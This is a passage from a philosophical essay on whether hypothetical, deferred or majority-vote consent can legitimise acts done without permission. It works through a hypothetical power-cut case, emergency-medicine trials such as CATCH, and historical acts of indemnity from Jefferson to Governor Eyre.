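That limit matters a great deal in the grid case because the controller shut off power to the three districts rather than ordering residents to do anything. If the city had ordered everyone to turn off their air conditioning for an hour, normative consent might explain why residents had to comply, even if the order was slightly mistaken. But the city needs permission for what the controller did to them, and Estlund (2011), in *Reply to Copp, Gaus, Richardson, and Edmundson*, says that normative consent "permits nothing". The city could argue that cutting the supply is more like playing a stereo than taking a car, since residents don't own electricity that never reaches them, but that argument is hard to make about a cut in which twelve people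 died.

### What the critics say

Edmundson (2011) argues that consent theories, including Estlund's, lack too many of the virtues of everyday consent to explain why people have to obey the state. In one of his examples, George "Foghorn" Wilson, a former child actor with a booming voice, starts ordering people around after a plane crash. The survivors should follow his orders because this helps them coordinate, but he doesn't seem to have any authority. Estlund agrees, and says the difference is that they can stop following Wilson as soon as he points them the wrong way.

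In another example, a wealthy man wrongly refuses to give $5 to a destitute person who needs food. Edmundson points out that we don't treat the money as though it now belonged to the poor person. Estlund answers that a transfer would permit the poor person to do things, such as guard the money from its former owner, and that his theory doesn't cover such permissions.

Edmundson also imagines someone who ought to have agreed to help with a move, and to take instructions while doing so, but never did. It would be odd to treat her as if she had agreed. Estlund accepts that she differs in some ways from someone who did agree. For instance, we might be grateful to a person who consented, but we have nothing to thank her for. He insists only that both are under the same authority. This concession is significant for anyone hoping that normative consent could replace actual consent, because it means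 the person herself has contributed nothing.

*Against Normative Consent* (Frank, 2016) argues that a duty to consent is either unnecessary or too vague to support a duty to obey. Suppose you have promised to lend each of your neighbours one garden tool a month. You have to consent to lend something, but you can choose which tool and when. If you had promised Judy the hedge trimmer for an hour straight after a meeting, she wouldn't need your consent again when the meeting ended. Similarly, if people already have a duty to obey the law, requiring them to consent adds nothing. If they have only a more general duty, such as to support justice, they may be able to fulfil it without agreeing to obey.

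Frank applies this to Joe, arguing that if Joe has any duty, it is to do whatever best deals with the emergency. If that means obeying the flight attendant, he already had a duty to obey her before she asked for his agreement, and a promise would only reassure her.

Estlund had already answered a similar objection. In his example, a driver asks a passenger to agree to follow his instructions about looking after the car. Refusing would be so rude that it might be wrong, even if the driver has no authority yet. So the facts that require someone to agree to authority need not already establish it. The example supports this point, but it is less clear that a passenger who refuses comes under the driver's authority anyway, since he might only have behaved badly.

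Frank's explanation seems to fit emergencies better. Joe should help because people around him are injured, and he would have just as much reason to help if the flight attendant had never asked him to agree to anything. Likewise, if residents would have been wrong to refuse a share of the outage, this is because a collapse would have killed people. The controller's defenders can already point to that danger, so normative consent adds little to their case.

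### What exactly would residents have agreed to?

In the grid case, the residents would have agreed under some conditions but not others. Their answer depends on whether we imagine asking them before or after they know their district, and on which alternatives we offer them.

To see this, suppose that the controller's figure of 200 deaths is right, that those deaths would have been spread evenly across the city, and that residents care only about their own chances of survival. Suppose also that the controller could have rotated the outage. Sharing three six-hour cuts equally among the ten districts would have left each without power for an hour and 48 minutes. Shorter cuts are less dangerous, so suppose that rotation would have killed four people, also spread evenly. The table shows what residents would choose, with the risk of death per 100,000 people under each option.

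| What residents know | Options | Three districts | Other seven districts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not their district | Actual cut or collapse | Cut (1.2 against 20) | Cut (1.2 against 20) |
| Their district | Actual cut or collapse | Cut (4 against 20) | Cut (0 against 20) |
| Not their district | Actual cut or rotation | Rotation (0.4 against 1.2) | Rotation (0.4 against 1.2) |
| Their district | Actual cut or rotation | Rotation (0.4 against 4) | Cut (0 against 0.4) |

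If the only alternative was a collapse, everyone would have agreed to the cut, including people who knew they would lose power, assuming the deaths in a collapse would have been spread evenly. If fewer than twelve of those 200 deaths would have been in the three districts that lost power, people there would have been safer in a collapse and would have refused. Someone who knew she would be one of the twelve people killed by the cut would also have refused, unless she expected to die in a collapse too.

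Once rotation is an option, everyone rejects the actual cut if they don't know their district. If they do know, 700,000 people prefer the actual cut and 300,000 prefer rotation. So a defender of the controller can truthfully say that every resident would have agreed, and a critic that every resident would have refused. Real residents would also care about fairness and their families, which would change the numbers, but we would still have to decide which question to ask.

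Asking people who don't know their district stops them from choosing a rule just because someone else will bear the burden. But it also removes much of what distinguishes one resident from another, and with the motives assumed here, anyone would give the same answer. Their answer is a good argument that rotation is fairer, but we learn very little from it about the will of any particular resident. It is therefore open to the objection that the justification comes entirely from the reasons for rotation, not from the hypothetical agreement.

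If we ask what people would have agreed to knowing their district, we stay closer to what they actually want, but then 70% of them would put the whole burden on the other 30%. The fact that they would have agreed doesn't entitle them to give up other people's claims.

The choice of options is easier to settle. Rotation shouldn't be on the list if the grid's equipment made it impossible. If rotation was possible but nobody had programmed the controller to consider it, leaving it off would let the controller's designers decide what residents could have agreed to. In that case, the unanimous yes in the first two rows shows only that people would prefer this cut to a disaster.

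### Predicting the answer

Even when we know which question to ask, we can only predict how someone would have answered it. That prediction is evidence of hypothetical consent, but it may also be evidence of something else, such as whether the act is right. Enoch compares this to asking "What would Jesus do?" A Christian can use the question as a guide without thinking that an act is right because Jesus would do it. If you gently touch a sleeping passenger to wake her at the last stop, her probable agreement may likewise be only a sign that there is nothing wrong with doing so.

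In medicine, relatives often have to predict what a patient would want. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler pooled 16 studies of how well they do it in *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (2006). Patients said which treatments they would want in imagined illnesses, and their surrogates, mostly relatives, tried to guess their answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time, and did no better if the patient had chosen them or had already discussed treatment with them.

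Researchers have since tried to predict individual answers with language models. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park et al., 2024) used two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans to simulate each person's answers to a standard social survey. The simulations matched people's answers 85% as well as the people matched their own answers when they retook the survey two weeks later.

A broader test gave worse results. Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement*, simulated members of an American survey panel from their many earlier answers, then compared the simulations with the real people in 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes. The average correlation was only about 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Detailed personal data helped to show how people differed from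 one another, but did little to improve predictions of a particular person's exact answer. Newer models may do better.

A model can also predict a city's total correctly while getting many individuals wrong, if its errors cancel out. That might be good enough for planning but not for consent, because a correct total doesn't show which residents would have given up their claims. If a predictor were right about 68% of the residents, as the surrogates were about treatment choices, it would be wrong about 320,000 people.

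Even if a model could predict every resident's answer perfectly, its predictions wouldn't be consent. Enoch mentions an example by the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil, in which you want to borrow a book from a colleague who is away. He would gladly say yes if you asked, but he would resent your taking the book without asking. So you can predict his answer correctly and still not have his permission.

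A resident who is actually asked can also set conditions. She might agree to lose power only if someone first checks on the old man upstairs, and the city would then have to arrange the check or go without her consent.

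## How well does asking afterwards work in emergency medicine?

Doctors who test emergency treatments often enrol patients first and ask for consent later, because few patients can answer at the time. *Views on consent approaches used in emergency and critical care research* (Mahon, Hays and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 498 critically ill patients in which only 2.6% could consent before researchers assigned them to a treatment. Only about a third recovered enough to consent later. Waiting for a relative's consent can be dangerous. In one trial, hospitals that required it in writing before treatment delayed treatment by 1.2 hours on average, which corresponded to a higher risk of death.

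Enrolling an unconscious patient in a trial is harder to justify than treating her. A doctor who treats her chooses what he thinks is best for her. In a randomised trial, researchers assign her treatment by chance, and they also want to learn something that will help other people. Her presumed wish to survive is a good reason to give her a transfusion, but it doesn't obviously justify enrolling her in the trial.

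### Deferred and waived consent

With deferred consent, researchers enrol a patient and later ask her or a relative for permission. With waived consent, they don't carry out a full consent procedure before or after enrolment. *A comprehensive systematic review of stakeholder attitudes* (Furyk, McBain-Rigg and colleagues, 2018) quotes the Declaration of Helsinki, the main international statement of research ethics. The Declaration permits enrolment without consent if the research can't wait and an ethics committee has approved the study, but researchers must ask as soon as possible for consent to keep the patient in the study. Australian guidelines add that there must be no reason to suspect the parents would refuse. That condition relies on hypothetical consent, the assumption that the parents would have agreed, which researchers can check by asking them later.

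Since 1996 the United States has had its own procedure, the exception from informed consent. *Patient and surrogate attitudes via an interviewer-administered survey* (Campwala, Guyette and colleagues, 2020) sets out its conditions. The patient's condition must be life-threatening, existing treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, and the trial must offer her a prospect of direct benefit. To be effective, the treatment must also need to be given before doctors could practicably get consent. Before the trial starts, researchers have to publicise it, consult the community and give people a way to opt out. After enrolling a patient, they notify her or a relative and ask about continuing in the trial. Mahon and colleagues count this as waived consent, although in practice it overlaps with deferred consent.

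Consultation may reach very few of the people who end up in a trial. Campwala and colleagues interviewed 93 patients and relatives from a trial that gave some badly injured people plasma, the liquid part of blood, in air ambulances. None of them had heard of the trial through the consultation, or known that they could opt out by requesting a bracelet. Eight said they would have opted out if they had known. Some may have forgotten the publicity, since the interviews took place a median of three and a half years after enrolment and nearly half of those interviewed didn't remember the enrolment.

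A consultation gives researchers only the views of the people who attend, even if many do. Furyk, McBain-Rigg and colleagues (2017), in *Qualitative evaluation of a deferred consent process in paediatric emergency research*, interviewed 39 Australian parents who had recently taken a child to an emergency department. Most supported deferred consent, but they were less keen on community consultation. One parent objected that "everyone doesn't have the same opinion as me".

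### What a refusal can still do

The best evidence on deferred consent comes from CATCH, a British trial of central venous catheters, the tubes that doctors insert into a large vein to give drugs and fluids. The trial compared three types already in routine use to see which best prevented bloodstream infections in children in intensive care. If a child arrived as an emergency, staff inserted a randomly chosen type and asked the parents for consent later, usually within 48 hours of admission.

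Woolfall, Frith and colleagues (2015), in *How parents and practitioners experience research without prior consent (deferred consent)*, point out that the term "deferred consent" is misleading here. It suggests that parents will decide about the catheter later, but nobody will ever ask them to. According to *Cost-Effectiveness of Pediatric Central Venous Catheters in the UK*, CATCH parents agreed to the use of their child's data, follow-up through routine medical records, and an extra half millilitre of blood whenever doctors needed a blood culture anyway. Staff had already collected some data and blood by the time they asked, but the parents could still decide whether researchers used them. So the parents gave ordinary consent to a small request about what happened next. Unlike Chwang's defence of subsequent consent, this didn't depend on anyone being able to consent to a past act.

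When parents refuse consent afterwards, some researchers withdraw the child from the trial and remove the data already collected, as Furyk and colleagues describe in their interview study. But they can't take back a drug the child has received. Other researchers keep the data gathered before the refusal. In *Trials using deferred consent in the emergency setting*, Fitzpatrick, Wood and Shepherd (2022) found that most patients and relatives approved of this in the studies that asked. But approving of it in a survey is easier than accepting it after refusing consent for your own child.

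### How many people agree

*Deferred Consent for Randomized Controlled Trials in Emergency Care Settings* (Harron, Woolfall and colleagues, 2015) reported how often CATCH staff obtained consent. The table gives the paper's figures, along with separate rates for children who survived and children who died, calculated from its counts. Those two rows cover the 1,298 emergency admissions where staff had a chance to approach the family.

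| Group | Consent obtained | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All emergency admissions | 984 of 1,358 | 72% |
| Emergency admissions, family approached | 984 of 1,178 | 84% |
| Emergency admissions, child survived | 891 of 1,147 | 78% |
| Emergency admissions, child died | 93 of 151 | 62% |
| Planned admissions, family asked beforehand | 441 of 641 | 69% |

The 72% in the first row is a share of all the families, including 180 whom staff never approached, so it is not the proportion of parents who said yes when asked. Harron and colleagues attribute the missing consents mainly to surviving children being discharged or transferred early, and to the difficulty of approaching parents whose child had died.

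Of the parents whom staff asked afterwards, 84% agreed, compared with 69% of those asked beforehand. Menon, O'Hearn and colleagues (2017) found a similar difference in a Canadian trial of a steroid for children with septic shock, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *Comparison of Consent Models in a Randomized Trial of Corticosteroids*, they reported that 35 of 42 families (83%) agreed when asked afterwards, against 15 of 26 (58%) asked beforehand. These differences suggest, but do not establish, that people agree more readily after treatment.

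Neither comparison can show this. In CATCH, the parents asked beforehand had children coming in for planned surgery, so their situation was very different from an emergency. In the Canadian trial, ethics boards at five of the seven hospitals allowed deferred consent, and the hospitals had different rules about when to use it. The two groups of families may have differed in how ill their children were, or in which staff approached them. The numbers are also small, so a simple 95% confidence interval for the difference is wide, running from about 4 to 48 percentage points.

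Even if researchers had chosen at random which families to ask afterwards, they would have changed several things at once. Parents are often calmer later. In one study that Mahon and colleagues describe, 29% of relatives who had refused to enrol a critically ill patient said they would have agreed if asked later, and 67% had been too worried to consider research at all. The request is also smaller, since parents asked beforehand decide whether their child will get an experimental treatment, while parents asked afterwards mostly decide whether researchers can use the data and whether the child stays in the study. These differences are hard to separate from any effect of the treatment having already been given. Doing so takes the kind of experiment that psychologists have run on approval of past decisions.

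Few people withdraw under the American exception. In five trials in the United States and Canada, with 35,442 patients over twelve years, 7.7% of trauma patients and 0.3% of cardiac arrest patients withdrew after notification. Those who stayed in may have approved, but they may also not have cared, or have seen no point in leaving a trial whose treatment had ended weeks earlier. Most people whose hearts stop outside hospital die, and the median time to notification for the cardiac arrest patients ranged from six to 28 days, so many of them died before they could have withdrawn.

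### Patients who die before anyone asks

In some emergency and intensive care trials, as many as 60% of patients die, often before researchers have asked them or a relative about staying in the trial. If researchers leave these patients out, they can get the wrong answer about the treatment. Suppose 20 out of 100 patients given a new drug die on the first day, compared with 10 out of 100 given the standard treatment. If the researchers start asking for consent on the second day and use data only from people who agree, they will find no first-day deaths in either group, and the drug will look as safe as the standard treatment.

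The effect in CATCH was much smaller. Among the 1,298 children whose families staff could have approached, 12% died, compared with 9% of those with consent. Harron and colleagues suggest that ethics committees could let researchers use data they have already collected when their best efforts to obtain consent fail. That would make the results more accurate, but it would mean giving up on consent for the patients who fared worst.

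Researchers could ask the relatives instead, but Mahon and colleagues found no consensus among survivors of critical illness and their families on whether to do this, although most bereaved parents said they would want to know about the trial. Opinion surveys also tend to miss bereaved relatives. When Campwala and colleagues began telephoning, 41 of the 169 patients enrolled at their hospital had already died. They interviewed only nine relatives of patients who had died, and seven people declined because the death was too painful to discuss.

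In the grid case, twelve missing votes among a million residents would make no visible difference to the 68%. They matter because the people who died had the strongest complaint against the cut, and a vote among survivors can't include it. Their relatives can vote, but only about their own losses. To learn how much harm the cut did, the city has to look at death records and hospital admissions.

### What people approve of

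Mahon and colleagues reviewed 145 studies from 26 countries and concluded that people generally accept alternatives to prior consent, including deferred consent. In all but one of the studies of patients and relatives with direct experience of deferred consent, between 61% and 100% found it acceptable. Waived consent was less popular, with acceptance of around 50–60% in some studies and clear opposition in others. Mahon and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the review, including that one researcher extracted all the data, that the original studies asked about acceptability in very different ways, and that about a quarter had a high risk of bias from people who didn't respond.

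Approval falls as the risk rises. In one survey in the review by Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 92% of respondents were willing to join an emergency study with minimal risks, but only 67% if the risks were moderate. Real trials show the same pattern. After a trial comparing blood sugar targets in intensive care, 95.6% of participants accepted deferred consent. After ESCAPE, a trial in which surgeons removed clots from the brains of stroke patients, 78% of respondents opposed the way researchers had enrolled them. The ESCAPE survey had only a few dozen respondents, and the trials differed in more than risk, so the survey in the review is better evidence. Still, approval of a catheter trial is poor evidence of what people think about a decision that may kill them.

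Approval also depends on the outcome. Campwala and colleagues asked respondents three times in one telephone call whether they agreed with the use of the exception for their own or their relative's enrolment. At first 88% agreed. After hearing that plasma had reduced deaths, 95% did, but only 80% agreed when asked to imagine that it had made no difference or done harm. The decision to enrol the patient was the same each time. People who hear the same question three times may guess that they are supposed to change their answer, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

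Many of these respondents may have understood the trial differently from the researchers when they approved of it. Even given the good result, only 43% agreed with assigning treatments at random, which was the basis of the trial. About 80% thought that doctors who do medical research care only about what is best for each patient. Someone who believes this may say yes because she thinks a doctor chose the treatment that was best for her.

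People can also support a particular trial while rejecting the practice behind it. In one American study, researchers trained residents of whole buildings to respond to cardiac arrests, under the exception from informed consent. The residents strongly supported the trial, but many told interviewers they strongly opposed waiving consent in general. Similarly, a grid resident might approve of the cut but not of installing the controller.

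### Where the comparison with a city breaks down

Woolfall and colleagues surveyed parents from CATCH and found that 93% of those asked for consent afterwards were satisfied with the process. Some had been shocked or angry at first, but this passed once staff explained why they hadn't asked earlier and that all the catheters were already in normal use. Only 36% of eligible families took part in the survey, and few of them had refused consent or lost a child, but the results are still encouraging evidence that people can accept an honest explanation afterwards.

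British law allows researchers to enrol a child without prior consent if, at the time, treatment is urgent, the trial requires urgent action, asking first isn't reasonably practicable and an ethics committee has approved the procedure. If every CATCH parent had later refused, the researchers would have lost their data but would still have been entitled to insert the catheters, so the parents' acceptance need not be what made the enrolment legitimate. Hospitals therefore don't rely on later consent to authorise what they did, as a city would if it used a vote to authorise last year's power cut.

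American rules also require emergency research to offer some prospect of benefit to the patient herself, and many other countries have similar requirements. The three districts lost power for the sake of the whole city, and the twelve people who died may have gained nothing from it. Hospitals also can't easily ask people in advance, because they can't tell which healthy people will need emergency treatment next month. The city knew who its residents were, so it had less excuse than the air ambulance researchers for not reaching them.

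The two cases also differ in what happens to people who say no. In CATCH, a mother who refused took her own child out of the trial, whatever the other parents decided. A resident who votes against the controller stays connected to the same grid as everyone else if 68% vote for it.

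## Can a legislature or an electorate approve for everyone what was done without authority?

A legislature's vote, unlike a mother's refusal in the CATCH trial, binds people who opposed it and people who had no vote. Locke explained this by saying that each member of a community has already agreed to let the majority decide. Even if he was right, letting the majority choose what the community will do isn't obviously the same as letting it approve what someone has already done to some members without authority.

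Governments have long asked for this kind of approval, often after wars and rebellions. Sometimes they want the legislature to ratify an act as its own, and sometimes only an indemnity for the official. Depending on which the government gets, the people the official harmed can lose a great deal or nothing at all.

### Locke's permission in advance

Locke thought that rulers would sometimes have to act without legal authority, or even against the law, because legislatures are slow and can't foresee everything. He called the power to do this for the public good "prerogative". One of his examples was pulling down an innocent man's house to stop a fire spreading from the house next door. Like many residents of the three districts, the owner bears a loss to protect other people.

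In Locke's account, rulers may use this power because the people permit it. The legal scholar Oren Gross (2003), in *Chaos and Rules*, reads this as a general permission, given in advance by acquiescing. On his reading, nobody has to approve the particular act afterwards, and the ruler gets the benefit of the doubt. If the people think the ruler has abused the power, all they can do is revolt. McCardle (2022), in *Extra-Positive Legal Measures*, disputes part of this reading, arguing that Locke treated the public good as a higher law that both empowers and limits the ruler, and that he expected people to allow good princes more freedom than bad ones.

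Locke also saw a danger in that freedom. He repeated a saying that the reigns of good princes were the most dangerous to their people's liberties, because worse rulers would later treat what the good ones had done as a precedent. Similarly, if a city lets one successful power cut pass without comment, someone may later cite it to justify a worse one.

### Madison's convention and Jefferson's guardian

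Some of the American founders wanted the people to approve the particular act. In 1787 the states sent delegates to Philadelphia to revise the Articles of Confederation, but the delegates wrote a new constitution instead. James Madison defended them in *Federalist* 40, one of the essays urging Americans to adopt the new constitution. He denied that the convention had exceeded its powers, but argued that if it had, circumstances had required it to, and the people's approval would wipe out any earlier irregularities.

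This claim is easier to accept than it first appears, because the convention only proposed a constitution, which had no force until enough states approved it. The people therefore agreed to the constitution before it affected them, and their approval made up only for a fault in how it had been proposed. The constitution also applied only to states that had approved it, so North Carolina and Rhode Island stayed out at first. The grid vote, by contrast, comes after the harm, and no district can stay out of the result.

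Thomas Jefferson's request for approval is closer to the grid case. In 1803 he bought Louisiana from France, although he believed the federal government had no constitutional power to do so. He compared himself to a guardian who makes a good but unauthorised bargain for a child in his care. When the child grows up, the guardian tells him, "I pretend to no right to bind you: you may disavow me". If the young man disavows him, the guardian must get out of trouble as best he can.

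Jefferson's guardian is asking for ratification in the strict sense. The offer is fair because the young man can still refuse the bargain and leave the guardian with the loss. But the comparison works only because there is one young man, who speaks for himself. A city's million residents may give different answers, and a vote imposes the majority's answer on all of them. A resident who disavows the power cut also can't pass her loss back to the person who arranged it, because she has already spent six hours without electricity.

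Jefferson thought that an official who broke the law in an emergency should submit to his country's judgment. But Gross points out that Jefferson admitted in a private letter, not in public, that the Louisiana Purchase went beyond the Constitution.

### Captain Little and President Lincoln

During hostilities with France in the late 1790s, Congress authorised the president to have ships seized if they were sailing *to* French ports. President Adams ordered the navy to seize ships sailing to or *from* them. Captain George Little followed this order and captured the *Flying Fish*, a neutral Danish ship coming from a French port.

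In 1804 the Supreme Court held Little personally liable. Chief Justice John Marshall was at first inclined to excuse Little from damages because of the order, but concluded that a president's instructions couldn't legalise a trespass. In 1807 Congress reimbursed Little for the damages, interest and charges.

Gross calls this payment ratification, a word he uses for almost any form of public approval, but he agrees that Congress didn't mean to make the seizure legal. The payment was an indemnity. The court's ruling stood, the injured party had recovered damages, and the public paid for the president's mistake.

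Abraham Lincoln received both ratification and indemnity. When the Civil War began in 1861, he took emergency military measures while Congress was not in session. In July he told Congress that he had acted from public necessity, "whether strictly legal or not", and that he trusted it to ratify the measures. He also said he believed he had done nothing beyond Congress's own powers. This mattered because a legislature can't ratify an act it had no power to order. In August Congress ratified his measures concerning the armed forces and the militia.

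Lincoln had also suspended habeas corpus, the right of a prisoner to have a court decide whether his detention is lawful. In 1863 Congress passed an act that gave officials immunity from lawsuits over acts done on his orders, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1884. Like the payment to Little, this was an indemnity, but the loss fell on different people. Little's victims won their case before Congress spent taxpayers' money to protect him. A man whom soldiers had wrongly arrested in 1862 could lose his case because of the act, and would then bear the loss himself.

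Lincoln sometimes took another position, under which he needed no approval. In an 1864 letter he argued that otherwise unconstitutional measures might become lawful if they were indispensable to saving the nation. According to Gross, later presidents have invariably preferred to argue that the constitution already gives them the emergency powers they need. They have an obvious reason to prefer this argument, since a president who makes it never has to admit that he broke the law.

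### Breaking the law openly

Gross wanted to revive the older practice of officials admitting that they had broken the law. Writing after the attacks of 11 September 2001, he argued that governments facing a grave threat will do whatever they think necessary, even if the law forbids it. He thought changing the law to permit such acts was more dangerous than breaking it, because emergency powers tend to outlast emergencies. He called his alternative the Extra-Legal Measures model. In his main example, a prisoner has planted a bomb in a shopping mall, and the police are certain that only torture will make her say where it is.

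Under this model, the law still forbids torture without exception. An official who believes that only torture can prevent a catastrophe may decide to break the law, but she does so at her own risk and must be acting for the public good. Afterwards she must fully disclose what she did and acknowledge that it was illegal.

The public then judges her, directly or through its representatives. The legislature can pass an act of indemnity, and voters can show approval by re-electing a president who authorised the torture, if it was a major issue in the election. Prosecutors can decline to charge her, a jury can refuse to convict, or she can receive a pardon. If the public condemns what she did, or never decides, she may lose her job and face lawsuits or criminal charges. Even if it approves, her victim may be able to get compensation.

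Gross borrows the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's distinction between the question of what an official should do in a crisis and the question of whether any of the options is free of serious wrongdoing. The official may choose the best option and still have done something wrong that she must answer for. Gross thinks Locke failed to separate these questions because he treated whatever served the public good as right in every respect.

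He leaves the final judgment on both questions to the public but concedes that the public may get it wrong. If the public can be wrong, its approval can't be what makes the act right. The public can still decide what happens to the official and say whether it thinks she acted rightly.

### Does the risk of refusal restrain officials?

Gross claims that his model would deter abuse. An official can't be sure that citizens will approve, so she has a strong reason to break the law only when the stakes are very high. The more important the principle she violates, the less confident she can be of their approval. Knowing that she will have to explain herself publicly should restrain her too.

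One of his historical cases supports him. In 1815 General Andrew Jackson ignored a writ of habeas corpus in New Orleans and imprisoned the judge who issued it. The court fined Jackson $1,000 for contempt, which he paid himself. Madison, by then president, refused to approve his conduct, and Congress took 29 years to repay the fine. An officer who knew this would have had some reason to hesitate.

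But the deterrent weakens as approval becomes more predictable. If an official could go to prison for ten years but thinks the public is 95% likely to approve, her expected sentence is only six months. The legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus shows in *The Puzzle of Martial Law* (2009) that approval has often been predictable.

His main case is Jamaica in 1865. A protest outside the courthouse in Morant Bay turned violent, and the protesters killed eighteen people, nearly all of them white. Governor Edward Eyre declared martial law in the area. The uprising was effectively over within days, but he kept martial law in force for a month, during which his forces killed 439 black people, flogged 600 and destroyed about a thousand homes. George William Gordon, a political opponent of Eyre, had no part in the uprising, but Eyre had him moved from Kingston into the area under martial law. A military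 court there convicted Gordon of treason without proof of his involvement, and he was hanged.

Eyre then made sure that the local legislature passed an act of indemnity covering everything he and his officials had done. Dyzenhaus writes that colonial governments had a tacit bargain with the military, under which officers could more or less count on being indemnified, not being prosecuted, or both. In England, a committee that included John Stuart Mill brought private prosecutions against Eyre and two of the officers, but they failed.

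Gross could answer that Eyre didn't follow his model, because Eyre always insisted that he had acted lawfully. Still, officers who expected an indemnity had little reason to care whether their acts were lawful. Gross himself accepts that when people sue American federal officials for violating their constitutional rights, the government is practically certain to cover the officials' costs. He replies that the logic of personal liability still holds, and that officials may suffer in other ways even when approval is likely. Eyre did face an official inquiry and years of public controversy. But Gross's model relies heavily on uncertainty about approval to restrain officials, and routine indemnity leaves little uncertainty. The threat of personal consequences also can't deter an automated controller, although it might affect the people who install one.

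### What happens to the law and to the victims

The Victorian constitutional lawyer A. V. Dicey called an act of indemnity the "legalisation of illegality". He thought such acts proved that English officials had no general power to suspend the law in an emergency, since officials with that power would not have needed an indemnity. Dyzenhaus defends Dicey's broader view but grants that this argument seems rather hollow. A government that controls parliament can break the law and then have parliament legalise what it did.

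Dyzenhaus has also criticised Gross directly. According to McCardle, Dyzenhaus argues that Gross's model threatens the idea that law constitutes the state and that officials who act outside the law therefore have no authority. If that idea is right, an official who breaks the law to save lives has no more standing to decide for other people than a trespasser who makes the right cut to the grid.

Gross can accept much of this, because he agrees that the official acted illegally. He thinks admitting this protects the law better than stretching the law to cover what she did. He cites Justice Robert Jackson's dissent in *Korematsu v. United States*, the 1944 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a military order excluding Japanese Americans from part of the West Coast. Jackson wrote that such an order would probably not outlast the emergency, whereas a judgment approving it would lie about "like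 a loaded weapon" for later governments to use. If everyone acknowledges that an act was illegal, the rule against it stays in place. Gross admits that public approval might still create a political precedent and eventually change the law, but he says this couldn't happen without an informed public taking part.

McCardle is more concerned about the people whom officials harm. When a court rules that the state violated someone's rights, she gets a final and public statement that she was wronged, as well as money. McCardle argues that the statement loses its value if society treats the ruling as only one stage in a process where an election or an act of indemnity can produce a different answer. He thinks this damage remains even if she keeps her compensation.

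Gross's best reply comes from Justice Joseph Story. In an 1824 case, Story wrote that the legislature would no doubt indemnify an official who had acted justifiably in an emergency, but that a court must ask only whether he broke the law and, if so, give the injured party suitable redress. Congress reimbursed Little in this way, which does not seem to have taken anything away from the victims' victory in court. McCardle's objection is much stronger against the act of 1863, which could stop a victim from ever obtaining a ruling.

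McCardle would rely on judges instead of public approval. In his model, an official may break an ordinary law in an emergency if a court finds that she acted consistently with fundamental constitutional principles. The court would ask whether the danger was imminent and obvious, whether there was any realistic alternative, and how badly the measure violated basic rights. The court might rule only after the event, but it would judge her by a standard that already applied when she acted. In the grid case, it would have to find out whether the controller could have rotated the outage, which voters can ignore.

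### When the majority didn't bear the cost

A majority can easily approve of a burden that fell on somebody else. McCardle points out that emergencies often set majorities against ethnic, religious or political minorities. He objects that Gross judges what to do in an emergency by the greatest good for the greatest number, which ignores who bears the burden. In Jamaica, an extreme example, about 13,000 white people lived among 430,000 people who were black or of mixed race. Very few black Jamaicans could vote for the legislature that indemnified Eyre, so its majority represented hardly any of the people his forces had killed and flogged.

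Letting everyone vote would have made that indemnity less likely, but it doesn't protect an outnumbered group. Gross expects citizens of an established democracy to be suspicious of officials who break the law in their name. He considers limiting what a majority may approve, through entrenched rights or special protection for minorities, for example, but thinks such limits would be inconsistent with a theory that leaves the decision to the people. He relies instead on the public's own attachment to liberty, and argues that no constitution can save a people who have lost it. That may be true of a whole people, but it offers little reassurance to a minority whose neighbours care a great deal about liberty, but mainly their own.

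The grid case involved a disagreement of this kind, which the city's total does not show. Approval was 80% in the seven districts that kept their power and 40% in the three that lost it. If we assume for simplicity that all one million residents voted, the result was as follows:

| Residents | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Seven districts that kept power | 560,000 | 140,000 |
| Three districts that lost power | 120,000 | 180,000 |
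| Whole city | 680,000 | 320,000 |

The people who went without power rejected the decision by three to two, but their votes couldn't have changed the outcome. Even if every resident of the three districts had voted no, the 560,000 yes votes from the other districts would have passed the decision with 56%.

A defender of the controller can't use the 68% to show that those who bore the burden accepted it. The three districts weren't necessarily right, since their residents may have voted no in the hope of compensation, and people elsewhere may have voted yes because the cut didn't harm them.

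### What the 68% can settle

The city has one grid, so it needs a single decision on how to share out the next shortage, how much to spend on spare capacity and whether to hold an inquiry. If the city's usual procedures are legitimate, they give a majority the authority to decide these things even for residents who voted no. The majority would have had the same authority before the heatwave.

The majority can also decide how the city treats its officials. Suppose the manager who installed the controller broke a rule requiring the council's permission. She owed it to the city as a whole to follow that rule, so the city can forgive her, keep her in her job or pay her legal costs. A resident who thinks she should be dismissed has been outvoted, as happens in ordinary politics.

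However, the city also has duties to particular residents. A man whose father died in the heat may have a claim for negligence, and 680,000 voters cannot give it up for him any more than one neighbour could. If he voted no, nobody has waived his claim. Even if he voted yes, he may only have meant that the cut was better than a collapse, without meaning to give up his claim.

A separate vote in the three districts would be fairer, but it wouldn't solve this problem. If 60% of their residents had voted yes, we would have better evidence that people who bore the burden found it reasonable, but the remaining 40% would still have their own claims.

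American bankruptcy law offers a serious counterexample, since a majority of creditors can bind the rest to accept less than a company owes them. But creditors vote in classes with others who have similar claims, so people who are owed nothing can't outvote them. Anyone who votes no must still receive at least as much as she would in a liquidation. The rules also existed before the company went bankrupt, so lenders could take them into account. The grid vote had none of these protections. If the city wants a majority to settle individual claims, it should adopt them before the next heatwave.

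A legislature may have the legal power to cancel the claims anyway, as Congress did in 1863, but it would be overriding them and would need a good reason. The contentment of most people in other districts with the power cut is not a good reason to do this. Avoiding 300,000 lawsuits might be, if the city set up a fair compensation scheme in their place.

The residents who voted no haven't approved the cut either. Gross says that when the public decides whether to ratify, each member becomes morally and politically responsible for the decision. That is plausible for someone who voted yes, and perhaps for someone who didn't bother to vote, but much less so for the 320,000 who voted no. They may have to live with the policy and pay taxes towards it, but they can truthfully say that the cut was made without their agreement.

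The city could follow the example of Captain Little. Courts would decide what it owed to each resident, the city would pay, and voters would decide whether the manager should bear any of the cost. Paying $100 to everyone who lost power, for spoiled food and inconvenience, would cost $30 million, or $30 per resident if all million residents shared it equally through taxes. People in the three districts would each receive $70 after their share of the taxes, and people in the other seven would each pay $30 towards a decision that 80% of them approved. The families of the twelve people who died would have separate and much larger claims.

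## What must people know, and when must they speak, for later approval to count?

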